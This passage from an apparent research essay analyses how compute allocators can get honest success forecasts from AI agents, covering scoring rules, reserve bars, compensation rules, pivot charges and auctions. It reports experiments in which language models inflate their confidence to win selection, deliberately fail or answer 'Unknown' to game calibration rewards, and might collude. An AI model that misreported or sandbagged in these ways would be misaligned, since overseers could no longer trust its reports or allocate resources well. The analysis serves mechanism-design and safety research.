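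Calibration transfers much less reliably to new kinds of question. The model in *Rewarding Doubt* became better calibrated on medical questions but not on common-sense questions, although its ratings on common-sense questions did get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues describe their model's remaining error on unfamiliar tasks as high, and found that it could still give high confidence to contradictory answers. Both teams used small models and questions that a program can mark immediately. A research agent would need its calibration to carry over from such questions to projects that take weeks and have no answer key.

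### Failing on purpose to be right

An agent forecasting its own work can improve its score by making the work more predictable. Under a Brier score alone, a model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports 0 confidence gets a perfect score. *Rewarding Doubt* avoided this by settling the answer before the model reported its confidence.

Adding a reward for correctness also works if the penalty for miscalibration isn't too large relative to it. *Beyond Binary Rewards* subtracts a Brier penalty from the correctness reward, so an honest model with a chance p of being correct expects p − p(1 − p), which equals p². This always increases with p, so the model does best to give the answer it thinks most likely to be correct. If the Brier penalty is doubled, the expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5. A deliberate failure earns 0, so the model does better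 to fail on every question it would probably get wrong. With a logarithmic score in place of the doubled Brier penalty, the model does better to fail when p is below about 0.65.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, showed that models learn to do this in practice. When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on either score alone, its accuracy fell almost to zero on every dataset. When the reward combined correctness with a doubled Brier penalty, accuracy barely changed on one mathematics set but collapsed on another. On a version of HotpotQA, it fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones, which suggests that the model was selectively giving up on questions. Some of its replies were just "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

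Tan and colleagues prove that a strictly proper reward avoids the problem if a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one as the reported confidence approaches zero. Some of these rewards penalize overstatement more than equal understatement, and models trained on those were generally less overconfident.

The same temptation could arise in a funded project. An agent that updates its forecast halfway through and cares only about the forecast's accuracy could report a success probability of 0 and abandon the work. The risk is especially high for projects that are unlikely to succeed, because their agents already expect to fail. To prevent this, the agent has to gain more from success than it could gain by making failure certain.

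### A training signal or a payment

In these experiments, training on the score made some reports more likely than others, and the resulting habits remained after the rewards stopped. This did not depend on the model having a goal of scoring well or information about the formula. A score can also serve as an incentive, as when an allocator promises an agent more compute next month in return for accurate forecasts. The promise doesn't change the model's weights, so it works only if the agent has goals that the extra compute would serve, understands the terms and expects the allocator to keep the promise.

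Training can correct honest error because it changes how the model forms its confidence estimate. It can also correct a learned habit of overstatement if it rewards honest reports in situations like the one where the agent will make them. A deal can influence what the agent chooses to report and how much work it does before reporting. A sincere but overconfident agent already reports what it believes, so a deal can help only by getting it to do more work first.

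Current models may also need help working out which report has the highest expected payoff. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) offered models a menu of truthful and untruthful reports under two auditing policies. One policy gave the truthful report the highest expected payoff, and the other gave a higher payoff for leaving things out. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, models nearly always chose the report with the highest one, whether or not it was truthful. When they had only a description of the policy, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it had the highest expected payoff.

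Students in Danz and colleagues' study were less honest when they saw the payment numbers, but they had to combine a separate chance of winning for each outcome, while the models saw the combined figure. An allocator that offers a scoring rule as a deal should probably state the expected payoffs as well as the formula. It should also expect a model that follows payoffs this closely to report dishonestly when the payoffs reward it.

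### Comparing reports with and without a stake

To separate the two causes, an experimenter can ask about the same projects twice, once when nothing depends on the answer and once when a high answer wins the budget. The agent must have the same information both times. Let r₀ be the average report without a stake, r₁ the average with one, and s the share of projects that succeed. Then

r₁ − s = (r₁ − r₀) + (r₀ − s)

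The first term on the right estimates inflation, and the second estimates honest error. If an agent's reports average 0.45 without a stake and 0.60 with one, and 25% of the projects succeed, then 0.15 of the 0.35 excess is inflation and 0.20 is honest error.

Small differences in reported confidence may be noise. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models to rate the same answers again using equivalent wording, and the ratings moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Random changes largely cancel over a hundred projects, but one wording may push every report the same way, so the experimenter should use several wordings of each version. The rise of 0.218 that Zhou and colleagues measured when selection was at stake is well beyond this range. *The Confidence Game* (2026) also found that strategic incentives made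 models' reports less calibrated and less informative on real tasks.

Tone is another confounder. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three small models and found that attitude cues in a prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its link to the models' internal probabilities. A prompt about winning a budget may sound more upbeat than a neutral one. Reversing the stake would help rule out tone as the explanation. If the agent gains when the allocator refuses the project, a strategic agent should lower its report, while a sincere one has no reason to change it.

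The comparison can still miss habitual inflation. An agent rewarded in training for confident proposals may overstate its chances even when the prompt mentions no stake, and researchers would then mistake the habit for honest error. Bets like those in the contract experiment could expose it, since an agent that reports 0.80 but refuses a bet at even odds either dislikes risk or doesn't believe its own number.

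Researchers can also look inside the model. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with an option not to answer. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished high confidence from low. When they strengthened the pattern, the model declined fewer questions, and when they reversed it, the model declined more. The model's stated confidence and the probability it gave to its answer each captured only part of this pattern. If a similar pattern exists for long projects, reported confidence that rises with the stake while the pattern does not change would be good evidence of inflation. So far, the evidence comes from short factual questions, where the model can produce its answer in a single step.

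## Why a proper score fails once the report wins the budget

A proper score makes honesty the best choice for an agent that cares only about its score. Boutilier also accounted for the agent's stake in the decision. For the funding example, the result follows from a few assumptions.

The allocator rewards the agent with a Brier score multiplied by a weight η, so a larger η makes accuracy matter more. It also announces a threshold and funds every project whose report reaches it. An agent that wins the budget receives its private benefit, b, on top of the weighted score. The agent knows η, b and the threshold, and chooses the report with the highest expected total reward. For now, assume that the allocator eventually learns how refused projects would have turned out, so every agent gets a score.

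Take an agent whose belief is a distance d below the bar. If it reports honestly, it gets its best expected score but no budget. A report that stops short of the bar lowers the expected score and still wins nothing, while a report above the bar lowers the score more than necessary. The only lie worth considering is to report the bar exactly. This costs ηd² in expected score and gains b, so the lie pays whenever

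b > ηd²

In the running example, b is 0.04, η is 1 and the bar is the funding threshold, 0.30. Lying benefits the agent if d is less than √0.04, or 0.20, so every agent with a belief between 0.10 and 0.30 claims 0.30. An agent that believes 0.15 gives up 0.0225 in expected score and gains 0.04. An agent that believes 0.05 would give up 0.0625 by claiming 0.30, so it reports honestly and the allocator refuses its project.

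This band of dishonest agents has width √(b/η), so the allocator has to quadruple η to halve it. With η at 4, agents between 0.20 and 0.30 lie, and with η at 100, only those between 0.28 and 0.30 do. No finite η eliminates the band. The gain from clearing the bar is always b, while the expected score lost by lying shrinks with the square of the agent's distance from the bar, so an agent close enough to the bar gains more than it loses. Narrowing the band to one percentage point would require a gap between the best and worst scores of 10,000 times the private benefit.

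Switching to a logarithmic score doesn't help much, because its penalty for a small lie also shrinks with the square of the lie's size. With the same weight of 1, agents whose true confidence is between about 0.18 and 0.30 would lie. When Zhou and colleagues added a Brier score to the benefit of being selected, language models behaved roughly as this argument predicts. The average rise in stated confidence fell by about two thirds, to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff.

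An agent can learn to overstate its chances without calculating any of this. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) analyzes reinforcement learning with a reward that combines a Brier score and a benefit from approval. Suppose a model's reports vary randomly around its belief. Reports that are too high and too low by the same amount lose the same score, so the score alone doesn't push the average report up or down. But the high reports win approval more often, so training raises the average. The proof covers a common class of symmetric distributions, including the normal distribution. The inflation can be hard to detect from outcomes, because the number of projects needed to detect an inflation of d grows as 1/d². That means on the order of 100 projects for an inflation of 0.10 and 2,500 for 0.02.

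Boutilier points out that keeping the bar secret would weaken the incentive to misreport but not remove it. Suppose agents think the bar is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40, when it is really 0.30. Raising a report by 0.01 within that range adds 5 percentage points to the perceived chance of funding. Agents with beliefs from 0.15 to 0.30 do best to report 0.10 more than they believe, and those with beliefs from 0.30 to 0.40 do best to report 0.40. The allocator now wrongly funds agents with beliefs between 0.20 and 0.30, a band half as wide as before, but some agents who had no reason to lie when they knew the bar now have one. Agents may also work out where the bar is from past decisions.

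### A budget proportional to the report

The trouble seems to come from the sudden jump at the bar, so the allocator might try giving each agent a share of the full budget equal to its report. If a full budget is worth b to the agent, a report of r brings a benefit of br, and the agent chooses r to maximize

br − η(r − p)²

Raising the report slightly changes this at the rate b − 2η(r − p), which is zero at

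r = p + b/(2η)

Every agent therefore inflates by the same amount, 0.02 in the running example. The allocator can subtract 0.02 from each report to recover the belief. It can even announce this, because lowering every budget by the same amount doesn't change what an agent gains by raising its report a little. Under a logarithmic score, the inflation is (b/η)r(1 − r), which depends on the report r, but an allocator that knows b and η can still recover the belief p.

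Under the Brier score, the subtraction fails for beliefs above 0.98. Agents who hold them can't add 0.02, so they all report 1 and the allocator can't tell them apart. Reports also crowd together in other models that discourage lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) shows that some senders always pool on the highest messages, however strongly lying is discouraged. This matters little for research funding, since few proposals are 98% certain to succeed.

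A larger drawback of a proportional budget is that a tenth of the compute may be useless if the task needs some minimum number of tokens. The allocator could instead allocate all the compute with a probability equal to the corrected report, which gives the agent the same incentive. But then, even though the allocator has learned the agent's beliefs, a project with a 0.10 chance of success gets the full 30 units one time in ten, and one with a 0.90 chance gets none one time in ten.

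### The best rule for the allocator

Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, prove that when the score is fixed and the allocator can choose only the approval rule, no rule can make good use of the reports while keeping them honest or even easy to correct. Their model lets the allocator attach any probability of funding to each report. Whenever some rule can sort the projects perfectly, the best rule is never a straight line, and only a straight line produces uniform inflation that one subtraction can remove.

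Suppose a rule never funds an agent whose belief is below 0.30. A report of 0.20 must then carry no chance of funding, because an agent that believes 0.20 could make that report honestly, and the same holds for every other report below 0.30. If the chance of funding is a straight-line function of the report, being zero from 0 to 0.30 makes it zero everywhere, so a straight-line rule that never funds a bad project can't fund any project.

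Lovén and Tarkoma also show that every agent reports honestly only under rules that ignore the reports. Any allocator that uses the reports therefore gives some agents a reason to misreport. The "endogeneity" in the title means that this distortion comes from the allocator's own best choice of rule.

Yet the allocator can still make the right decisions, because it can predict the distortion. It should set the bar above its funding threshold, at the point where an agent with a belief of exactly 0.30 would be indifferent between lying and telling the truth. Lovén and Tarkoma call this the *reserve* report. Under the Brier score, a reserve of R satisfies η(R − 0.30)² = b, so

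R = 0.30 + √(b/η) = 0.30 + √0.04 = 0.50

An agent whose actual confidence is 0.29 would lose 0.0441 in expected score by reporting 0.50, more than the 0.04 it would gain. An agent whose actual confidence is 0.31 would lose only 0.0361, so it lies and gets the budget.

| Agent's belief | Report with the bar at 0.30 | Funded? | Report with the bar at 0.50 | Funded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | No | 0.05 | No |
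| 0.15 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.15 | No |
| 0.29 | 0.30 | Yes | 0.29 | No |
| 0.31 | 0.31 | Yes | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.50 | Yes |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.60 | Yes |

With the higher bar, the allocator funds exactly the projects it would fund if it could read the agents' beliefs. The method works for every strictly proper score, although the reserve depends on the score. For a logarithmic score with a weight of 1, the reserve is about 0.44. The allocator doesn't need to know how many good and bad projects to expect. By contrast, the best reserve price in an auction generally depends on how the buyers' valuations are distributed.

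A reserve exists only if it is no higher than 1. For a funding threshold of t, the condition under the Brier score is

b/η ≤ (1 − t)²

With a threshold of 0.30, the private benefit can be as large as 0.49. With a threshold of 0.90, which an allocator might need if compute is very scarce, it can be at most 0.01, so the running example's 0.04 is too large. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) reached a similar condition for agents that can falsify a score at a quadratic cost, showing that perfect sorting is possible if approval is worth little enough compared with that cost.

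If the private benefit b is too large, the allocator can fund a random subset of the agents that report 1. Suppose b is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.30. An agent at the threshold loses 0.49 in expected score by claiming certainty, so the allocator should fund such claims with probability 0.49/0.60, or about 82%. This keeps out every agent below 0.30, but it also turns away 18% of the good projects at random, and every funded agent has claimed certainty. Under a logarithmic score the problem doesn't arise, because a false claim of certainty has an infinite expected penalty.

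### How steep approval must be

A sharp cutoff at 0.50 causes problems if reports are noisy. Meyer and colleagues found that reports shift between equivalent wordings, so an agent aiming for 0.50 could say 0.46 and get nothing. The allocator may prefer to let the chance of funding rise gradually with the reported confidence.

Lovén and Tarkoma work out how gradual the rise can be. Suppose the chance of funding rises by Λ for each unit of the report. The calculation for the proportional budget, which had a slope of 1, then gives an inflation of Λb/(2η), or 0.02Λ here. An agent with a belief just above 0.30 has to raise its report by 0.20 to reach the reserve, and will do so only if Λ is at least 10. This minimum is the *critical slope*, which under the Brier score equals 2 divided by the distance from the threshold to the reserve.

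A sloped rule could give reports up to 0.40 no chance, then raise the chance in a straight line to certainty at 0.50. It sorts agents as well as the sharp bar does. More generally, the chance attached to a report r between 0.30 and 0.50 must not exceed (r − 0.30)²/0.04, or agents below 0.30 would gain by lying. A report of 0.40, for example, can bring at most a 25% chance. Any rule sorts perfectly if it stays within this limit, gives no chance to reports below 0.30, never falls as the report rises, and reaches certainty at 0.50.

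If the chance of funding rises more gently than the critical slope, some agents inflate their reports but not enough to be sure of funding. With a slope of 5, half the critical value, the allocator can still refuse every agent whose belief is below 0.30, but funding is certain only at a report of 0.55 or more. An agent that believes 0.31 reports 0.41 and has a 30% chance of funding, and only agents with beliefs of at least 0.45 are sure of it.

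The table compares the average net return per proposal, in the units of the running example, where a success is worth 100 and the compute costs 30. The returns exclude what the allocator pays in scores. The first column of returns assumes that beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the second from 0 to 0.40, so that most of the projects are poor.

| Rule | Beliefs from 0 to 1 | Beliefs from 0 to 0.40 |
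|---|---|---|
| Fund everything | 20.0 | −10.0 |
| Bar at 0.30 | 22.5 | −3.8 |
| Chance of funding equal to the corrected report | 18.3 | −0.7 |
| Gradual rise at half the critical slope | 24.2 | 0.7 |
| Bar at 0.50, or a rise at the critical slope | 24.5 | 1.3 |

The naive bar loses little when good projects are common, and the gradual rule loses almost nothing. When most projects are poor, the naive bar does worse than funding nothing, and the gradual rule gives up about two fifths of the possible return. In both cases, small departures from the critical slope reduce the return only slightly, because the loss grows with the cube of the shortfall. A slope of 9 instead of 10 loses less than 0.01 per proposal.

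### What the higher bar requires

The allocator has to know the private benefit b, or more exactly the ratio b/η. If b is really 0.09, a bar of 0.50 funds every agent with a belief above 0.20. If b is 0.01, agents with beliefs between 0.30 and 0.40 would lose more in score by exaggerating than they would gain from funding, so the allocator refuses projects it should fund. Lovén and colleagues add that when agents have different private benefits, there may be no single bar that works. An agent with a private benefit of 0.01 needs a bar of 0.40, and one with 0.09 needs a bar of 0.60.

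We can estimate the ratio from the reports. Agents that can profitably reach the bar all report 0.50, and the others report honestly, so there should be a gap of width √(b/η) just below 0.50. The bar is right if the highest refused reports are around 0.30, and too low if they are only around 0.20. This method works only if the agents share the same stake and respond to it precisely. An agent that expected to apply again could also disguise its stake by sending a few reports inside the gap.

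The model also assumes that an agent's belief equals its project's true chance of success. A higher bar does little about sincere overconfidence, since an agent that believes its project has a 0.77 chance of success can honestly clear a bar of 0.50, no matter how rarely its projects succeed.

Even when the decisions are right, the reports no longer match the agent's beliefs. A report of 0.50 means that the agent's belief is somewhere from 0.30 to 0.50. Lovén and Tarkoma consider this harmless if the report is used only to decide whether to approve, but harmful if someone else relies on the number, as when a clinician reads a triage score. It is also a problem when compute is short. If three agents believe 0.32, 0.40 and 0.48 and there is compute for only one project, all three report 0.50 and the allocator can't tell which project is best. If the agents know they are competing, each has a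 reason to report more than 0.50.

The most serious objection concerns agents that are honest regardless of the incentives. If such an agent believes its project has a 0.40 chance of success and reports 0.40, the allocator refuses it, even though the expected return is 40 on compute worth 30. A less scrupulous agent with the same belief reports 0.50 and gets the compute. The rule would therefore penalize the models that developers had successfully trained to be honest. If the results also fed back into training, those models would learn to inflate their reports.

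A real population of agents is likely to be mixed. Suppose a share h of them always report honestly, the rest respond to incentives as the theory says, and beliefs are spread evenly around the threshold. The bar that loses least is then

0.30 + 0.20(1 − h)

If half the agents are honest, no bar sorts them all correctly. Even at the best bar, 0.40, the allocator wrongly refuses honest agents between 0.30 and 0.40 and wrongly funds strategic ones between 0.20 and 0.30.

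A heavier score reduces the damage. With η at 4, the reserve falls to 0.40, so fewer honest agents lose out and each report indicates the agent's belief more precisely. Making reports fully honest also requires charging each funded agent an amount equal to its private benefit. Lovén and Tarkoma show that when there is a reserve and agents behave as the model assumes, this charge makes the reports truthful but doesn't improve the funding decisions.

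## Charging agents for the compute their reports win

The main alternative to a higher threshold is to charge each agent for the value of the compute its report wins. An agent then gains nothing by reporting higher confidence, honest agents are no worse off, and the allocator can use the reports to rank projects.

### Subtracting the private benefit

Boutilier calls the payment that does this a *compensation rule*. An agent's *net score* is this payment plus the agent's benefit from the allocator's decision. Boutilier proves that honesty maximizes the expected net score exactly when the payment is a proper score minus that benefit. The deduction cancels the benefit, so the net score is the proper score. Conversely, any net score that makes honesty the best choice is itself a proper score, so the payment must equal that score minus the benefit.

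In the running example, the allocator rewards every agent with its Brier score and deducts 0.04 from each agent it funds. An agent that believes 0.15 expects 0.8725 if it reports honestly. If it claims 0.30, it expects a score of 0.85, and the deduction cancels the 0.04 it gains from the budget, so its expected total is 0.85. Agents that believe 0.32, 0.40 and 0.48 would all have reported 0.50 under the higher bar. They now report their beliefs, so an allocator with compute for only one project can pick the best.

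The deduction can depend on the outcome. Boutilier's example is a division head who forecasts demand for a new product. She gains influence if the company approves the research but loses some if the product never appears, so the company would deduct different amounts in the two cases. The agent doesn't need to know the threshold. The allocator can announce the score and promise to deduct the agent's benefit from whatever it decides, then set the threshold after reading all the reports.

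If reporting is optional, an agent may stay silent when the deduction is larger than the score it expects. If the Brier score had a weight of only 0.04, a funded agent with a belief of 0.50 would expect a score of 0.03 and a deduction of 0.04. The allocator could add a fixed reward for every report. It could also require reports, which Boutilier notes managers sometimes do with their employees.

### When the benefit is known only roughly

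The allocator has to know the private benefit to deduct it. Suppose it knows only that the benefit is between 0.03 and 0.05, and charges 0.04. If the true benefit is 0.05, a funded agent keeps 0.01. By the rule from the previous section, agents within √0.01 = 0.10 of the threshold then lie, so those with beliefs between 0.20 and 0.30 report 0.30. If the true benefit is 0.03, agents with beliefs between 0.30 and 0.40 report just under 0.30 to avoid a charge that exceeds their benefit.

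Boutilier proves that if the allocator knows each benefit to within an interval of width δ, an agent can gain at most 2δ by lying. The limit falls to δ if the allocator uses the same point in every interval, such as the midpoint. With the lower limit, a Brier score with a weight of 1 keeps reports within √δ of beliefs. Here δ is 0.02, so the bound is 0.14. The actual distance is smaller because the allocator knows that a refusal is worth nothing to the agent.

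Because of the square root, a charge that is right to within 25% only halves the range of beliefs at which agents lie, from 0.20 to 0.10. But it reduces the allocator's loss by more than half, because the remaining lies concern projects near the threshold, where a wrong decision does little harm. With beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1, the allocator loses 0.5 per proposal when the charge is 0.01 too low, compared with 2.0 when it charges nothing. Boutilier suggests reducing the loss further by making the curve G bend more sharply near the threshold, so that agents lose more by lying where a lie can change the decision.

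The prospects are worse if the allocator doesn't know the agents' interests at all. Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study a city that consults experts before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. Some of the experts have ties to construction companies, and others own land that the barriers would make less valuable. The researchers prove that no finite budget for rewarding accuracy can rule out manipulation. The possible distortion grows in proportion to the experts' outside interests divided by the payment budget. When the city spends in proportion to the experts' average forecast, the distortion shrinks as it consults more experts. If the outside interest is instead a bribe from a company, a large enough payment budget can prevent manipulation entirely by making bribery unprofitable.

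### A fee and a prize

An allocator that only needs a yes or no can offer a contract instead of asking for a probability. An agent that accepts receives the compute, pays a fee and wins a prize R if the project succeeds. With a private benefit b and a funding threshold t, the allocator sets the fee at b + tR. An agent with belief p then expects

b − (b + tR) + pR = R(p − t)

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below t, so the agent accepts exactly when the allocator would want to fund it. With a prize of 1, the fee in the running example is 0.34. An agent that believes 0.15 expects to lose 0.15, so it declines. If it believes 0.50, it expects to gain 0.20 and accepts.

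The contract is much less sensitive to mistakes about b than a Brier score is. If the true benefit is 0.01 more than the allocator thinks, agents accept the contract at beliefs of 0.29 and above, instead of 0.30 and above. Under the compensated Brier score, the same mistake led agents with beliefs as low as 0.20 to lie. An agent just below the threshold loses almost no Brier score by lying, whereas its expected loss from wrongly accepting a contract grows in proportion to its distance from the threshold. The curve G for the contract is flat up to t and then rises in a straight line, so it bends only at the threshold, as Boutilier's advice would suggest. A larger prize makes the cutoff move less. With a prize of 10, the 0.01 mistake moves it by only 0.001.

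The prize also gives the agent a reason to make the project succeed, which an accuracy score doesn't. But it also makes a false success more valuable to the agent, so the allocator needs a reliable judge of the outcome.

The fee does not deter an agent that is sincerely overconfident. An agent that believes each project has a 77% chance of success, when only 22% succeed, will accept this contract every time and lose 0.12 per project on average, not counting the value it places on the compute.

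### Auctions and pivot charges

The contract doesn't show which of the accepted projects is best, and the allocator may not have enough compute for all of them. An auction can set the fee based on competing bids. In a *second-price auction*, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so its own bid affects whether it wins but not the price. Bidding more than the item is worth to it can therefore only make it win at a loss, and bidding less can only make it miss a profitable win.

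Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, apply this idea to stated success probabilities. Each provider of a language model reports its chance of giving an acceptable answer, p̂, and its cost, c. The provider's score is Vp̂ − c, where V is the value of an acceptable answer. The provider with the highest positive score does the work at its own expense. It receives V if the buyer's evaluator accepts the answer, and it pays the runner-up's score either way.

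Suppose two projects each need compute worth 30 and would be worth 100 if they succeeded. Agent A believes its project has a 0.50 chance of success and scores 20, while agent B believes its project has a 0.40 chance and scores 10. A wins, pays B's score of 10 on top of the 30 for compute, and expects a profit of 50 − 30 − 10 = 10. If B claimed 0.55, it would win with a score of 25, pay A's score of 20 on top of the 30, and expect a profit of 40 − 30 − 20 = −10. With only one bidder, there is no runner-up's score to pay, so the auction becomes the fee-and-prize contract with a fee of 30 and a prize of 100.

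The auction elicits each agent's expected profit, which carries less information than a full confidence report. For example, a claim of 0.60 at a cost of 40 earns the same score as one of 0.50 at a cost of 30. Chen and colleagues also note that a provider's best bid depends on its chance of satisfying the evaluator, which may differ from its chance of being right. In tests on six benchmarks, their auction gave a better average trade-off between quality and cost than five centralized methods, though its lead on one benchmark was tiny. The bids came from small networks trained to predict correctness, so the tests don't show whether a self-interested provider would bid honestly.

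A *pivot charge* extends the second-price rule to several winners. Each selected agent pays the value that the others lose because it was selected. Suppose two places are equally valuable and three agents report 0.60, 0.45 and 0.40. Without the top agent, the other two would both get places, worth 0.85 in total. When the top agent is selected, only the second agent also gets a place, worth 0.45, so the top agent pays the difference of 0.40. The second agent also pays 0.40, and the third pays nothing. If each selected agent also receives 1 when it succeeds, an agent expects to gain from being selected only if it believes its chance of success is above 0.40.

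### Six agents competing for two places

Zhou and colleagues tested these ideas on six agents, two each running on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For each of 200 web searches, every agent gathered documents and reported how likely the documents were to be relevant. The two agents with the highest reports had their documents used. An agent gained 1 for being selected, which equals the difference between the best and worst possible Brier scores.

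The researchers first recorded each agent's confidence with no payoff at stake, then asked again under different payoffs while keeping the agent's documents and evidence the same. The cutoff column counts only agents whose original confidence was too low for them to be selected.

| Payoff described to the model | Average change from a neutral repeat | Average distance from the original answer | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
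|---|---|---|---|
| None (neutral repeat) | 0 | 0.185 | 0.0% |
| Selection only | +0.218 | 0.387 | 95.8% |
| Selection and a Brier score | +0.070 | 0.225 | 51.6% |

With these payoffs, nearly every agent below the cutoff stood to gain by lying, because a lie could worsen its Brier score by at most 1. Yet only about half of these agents crossed the cutoff when the score was added. They may have been reluctant to lie, or may not have worked out that they would gain from it.

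Arithmetic seems to have been part of the reason. In the next experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave the models a tool that listed the expected payoff of each permitted report, without marking the best one. With the Brier score alone, the share crossing the cutoff rose to 75.3%. They also tested two payments that deduct the benefit of selection. *Compensated scoring* is Boutilier's rule with a Brier score. *Audited pivot scoring* adds a credit for successful selected work and a pivot charge.

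| Payment, with payoffs listed | Average distance from the original answer | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Same selection as with the original answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0.0% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Deducting the benefit removed almost all of the distortion. But the tool reduced the model's task to finding the largest number in a list. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the compensated payments on models without the tool, so we don't know whether a written promise to deduct the benefit would have the same effect.

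More accurate beliefs did not remove the need for better incentives. When the agents revised their confidence through a collaborative procedure, their average squared error fell from 0.414 to 0.198. The researchers then had software choose whichever report had the highest expected payoff under an uncompensated Brier score. These reports led to the same selections as the revised beliefs would have in only 2.5% of searches.

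A second setting used the same software. Six specialists diagnosed 50 database faults, and the allocator passed on two of the diagnoses. The success rate was 50.0% when the agents tried only to be selected, 62.7% with a Brier score added, and 90.7% with audited pivot scoring. These figures show how the payments would affect agents that calculate perfectly.

### What the pivot charge adds

Compensated scoring and audited pivot scoring both produce honest reports from agents that calculate perfectly. The pivot charge makes a difference when agents or allocators make mistakes. An agent whose belief is a small distance g below the cutoff loses g² in Brier score by reporting just above it. The pivot charge exceeds the agent's expected credit for success by an amount proportional to g, which is much larger than g² when g is small. When the researchers added random errors with a standard deviation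 of 0.05 to the software's payoff estimates, 18.6% of reports changed the selection under compensated scoring and 11.2% under pivot scoring. Matching this with a heavier Brier score would take about eight times the weight.

The pivot charge doesn't determine the report by itself. In one case, an agent with a belief of 0.165 would have done equally well under the charge alone with any report from 0.01 to 0.360, because none of them changed the selection. Adding the Brier score makes 0.165 the single best report.

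The most important test concerned mistakes about the private benefit. When the deduction matched the benefit exactly, both compensated and pivot scoring produced the honest selection in 100% of searches. When the true benefit differed from the deduction by 5%, compensated scoring did so in only about 15% of searches and pivot scoring in 46.5%. Drops this large make sense given the formulas. Under compensated scoring, an undeducted benefit of 0.05 makes crossing the cutoff worthwhile for agents up to √0.05, or about 0.22, below it. In this experiment, the second place was worth 0.63 times as much as the first, so under pivot scoring an agent at distance g below the cutoff would cross into second place only if 0.63g + g² was less than 0.05, which limits g to about 0.07. With six agents close together, even a distance of 0.07 is often enough to change which agents win or their order.

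Checking outcomes less often makes payments more variable. Zhou and colleagues check agents at random and scale up the payments that depend on outcomes to compensate. If each agent has a one in ten chance of being checked, those checked receive ten times the usual payment for their outcomes, and the others receive nothing for theirs. The expected payment is unchanged, but the variance of the payments was 15.4 times as high as with full checking in the web searches, and 30.1 times as high in the database task. In just over half the rounds, the allocator checked nobody. The extra variance doesn't matter to a risk-neutral agent, but it could distort the reports of a risk-averse one.

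Zhou and colleagues leave collusion for future work. In the auction between A and B above, B loses if it bids honestly, so it could bid 0 instead without being worse off and save A the payment of 10. Such collusion would be especially easy to arrange if both agents ran on the same model.

### Other auctions with language models

A model may not bid honestly even when an honest bid is its best one. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran a second-price auction for one item among three agents. The prompts gave the agents their values for the item, the highest being 90 and the next 65. The winner bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials with Llama 4 Scout, but in only 1 of 30 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where winning bids ranged from 75 to 100.

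The agent with the highest value won every trial with both models, so an allocator that looked only at who won would have missed the difference. The large gap between 90 and 65 hid the errors. Against a rival that valued the item at 80, a bid of 75 would have lost. Both models are well behind the best models of 2026, and it is much easier to bid honestly when the prompt states the value than when the bid depends on a belief about a research project.

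Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided this difficulty by training separate bidders. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), each agent bought an unfinished task, worked on it and sold it to the next, and the last agent collected a reward if the result was correct. A small network placed each agent's bids and learned from the agent's profits and losses, while the language models that did the work stayed fixed.

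In one experiment, the auction determined how much reasoning each competition mathematics problem got. Some agents proposed solutions, others checked or improved them, and one could bid to submit the current answer. Work continued only while another agent outbid the submitting agent. The auction reached 74.8% accuracy with an average of 0.28 revisions per problem. Revising every solution twice gave 71.8%, and a model prompted to decide when to revise reached 72.6% with 0.24 revisions.

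These bids aren't confidence reports. Most of the experiments used first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid, so agents do best to bid less than a task is worth to them. In the second-price auctions, the researchers made the agents bid their estimated values, so those runs don't test honesty either.

The study also shows that auctions depend on competition. In a chain of translation tasks with one agent for each step, a buyer without rivals could pay almost nothing. Agents earlier in the chain then went bankrupt because they couldn't cover their costs, and the market collapsed. Adding competitors with slightly different costs restored the market. An allocator selling compute faces less of this risk, because unrelated projects can bid for the same tokens and it can refuse to sell below cost.

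### What counts as payment to an AI agent

All these charges assume that the agent values the payment and that the allocator can express the private benefit in the same units. Zhou and colleagues state that their proof requires this and also requires the allocator to control the benefit. Their experiment met both conditions by design, since the prompt defined the value of selection and the payments on one numerical scale. In practice, an allocator might use training reward, points or future compute as the payment.

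Training reward is the easiest to adjust. A developer could offer an agent practice projects, with a reward of 0 for declining, 0.70 for accepting and succeeding, and −0.30 for accepting and failing. If p is the probability of success, the expected reward for accepting is p − 0.30, so training would favor accepting when p is above 0.30. This is the fee-and-prize contract with a prize of 1 and no private benefit. If funded projects also bring other rewards during training, the developer can estimate their average value from training records and subtract it.

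Even so, training may not produce the behavior that the reward favors in theory. Gemp and colleagues trained bidding networks in a simulated news market with two different methods. The market succeeded on 40.0% of tasks with PPO, a standard method, and on 73.4% with the other. In this setup, PPO judged each bid by comparing its profit with the bidder's running average. As competition raised prices, even winning bids earned less than the earlier average, so training lowered bids when it should have raised them.

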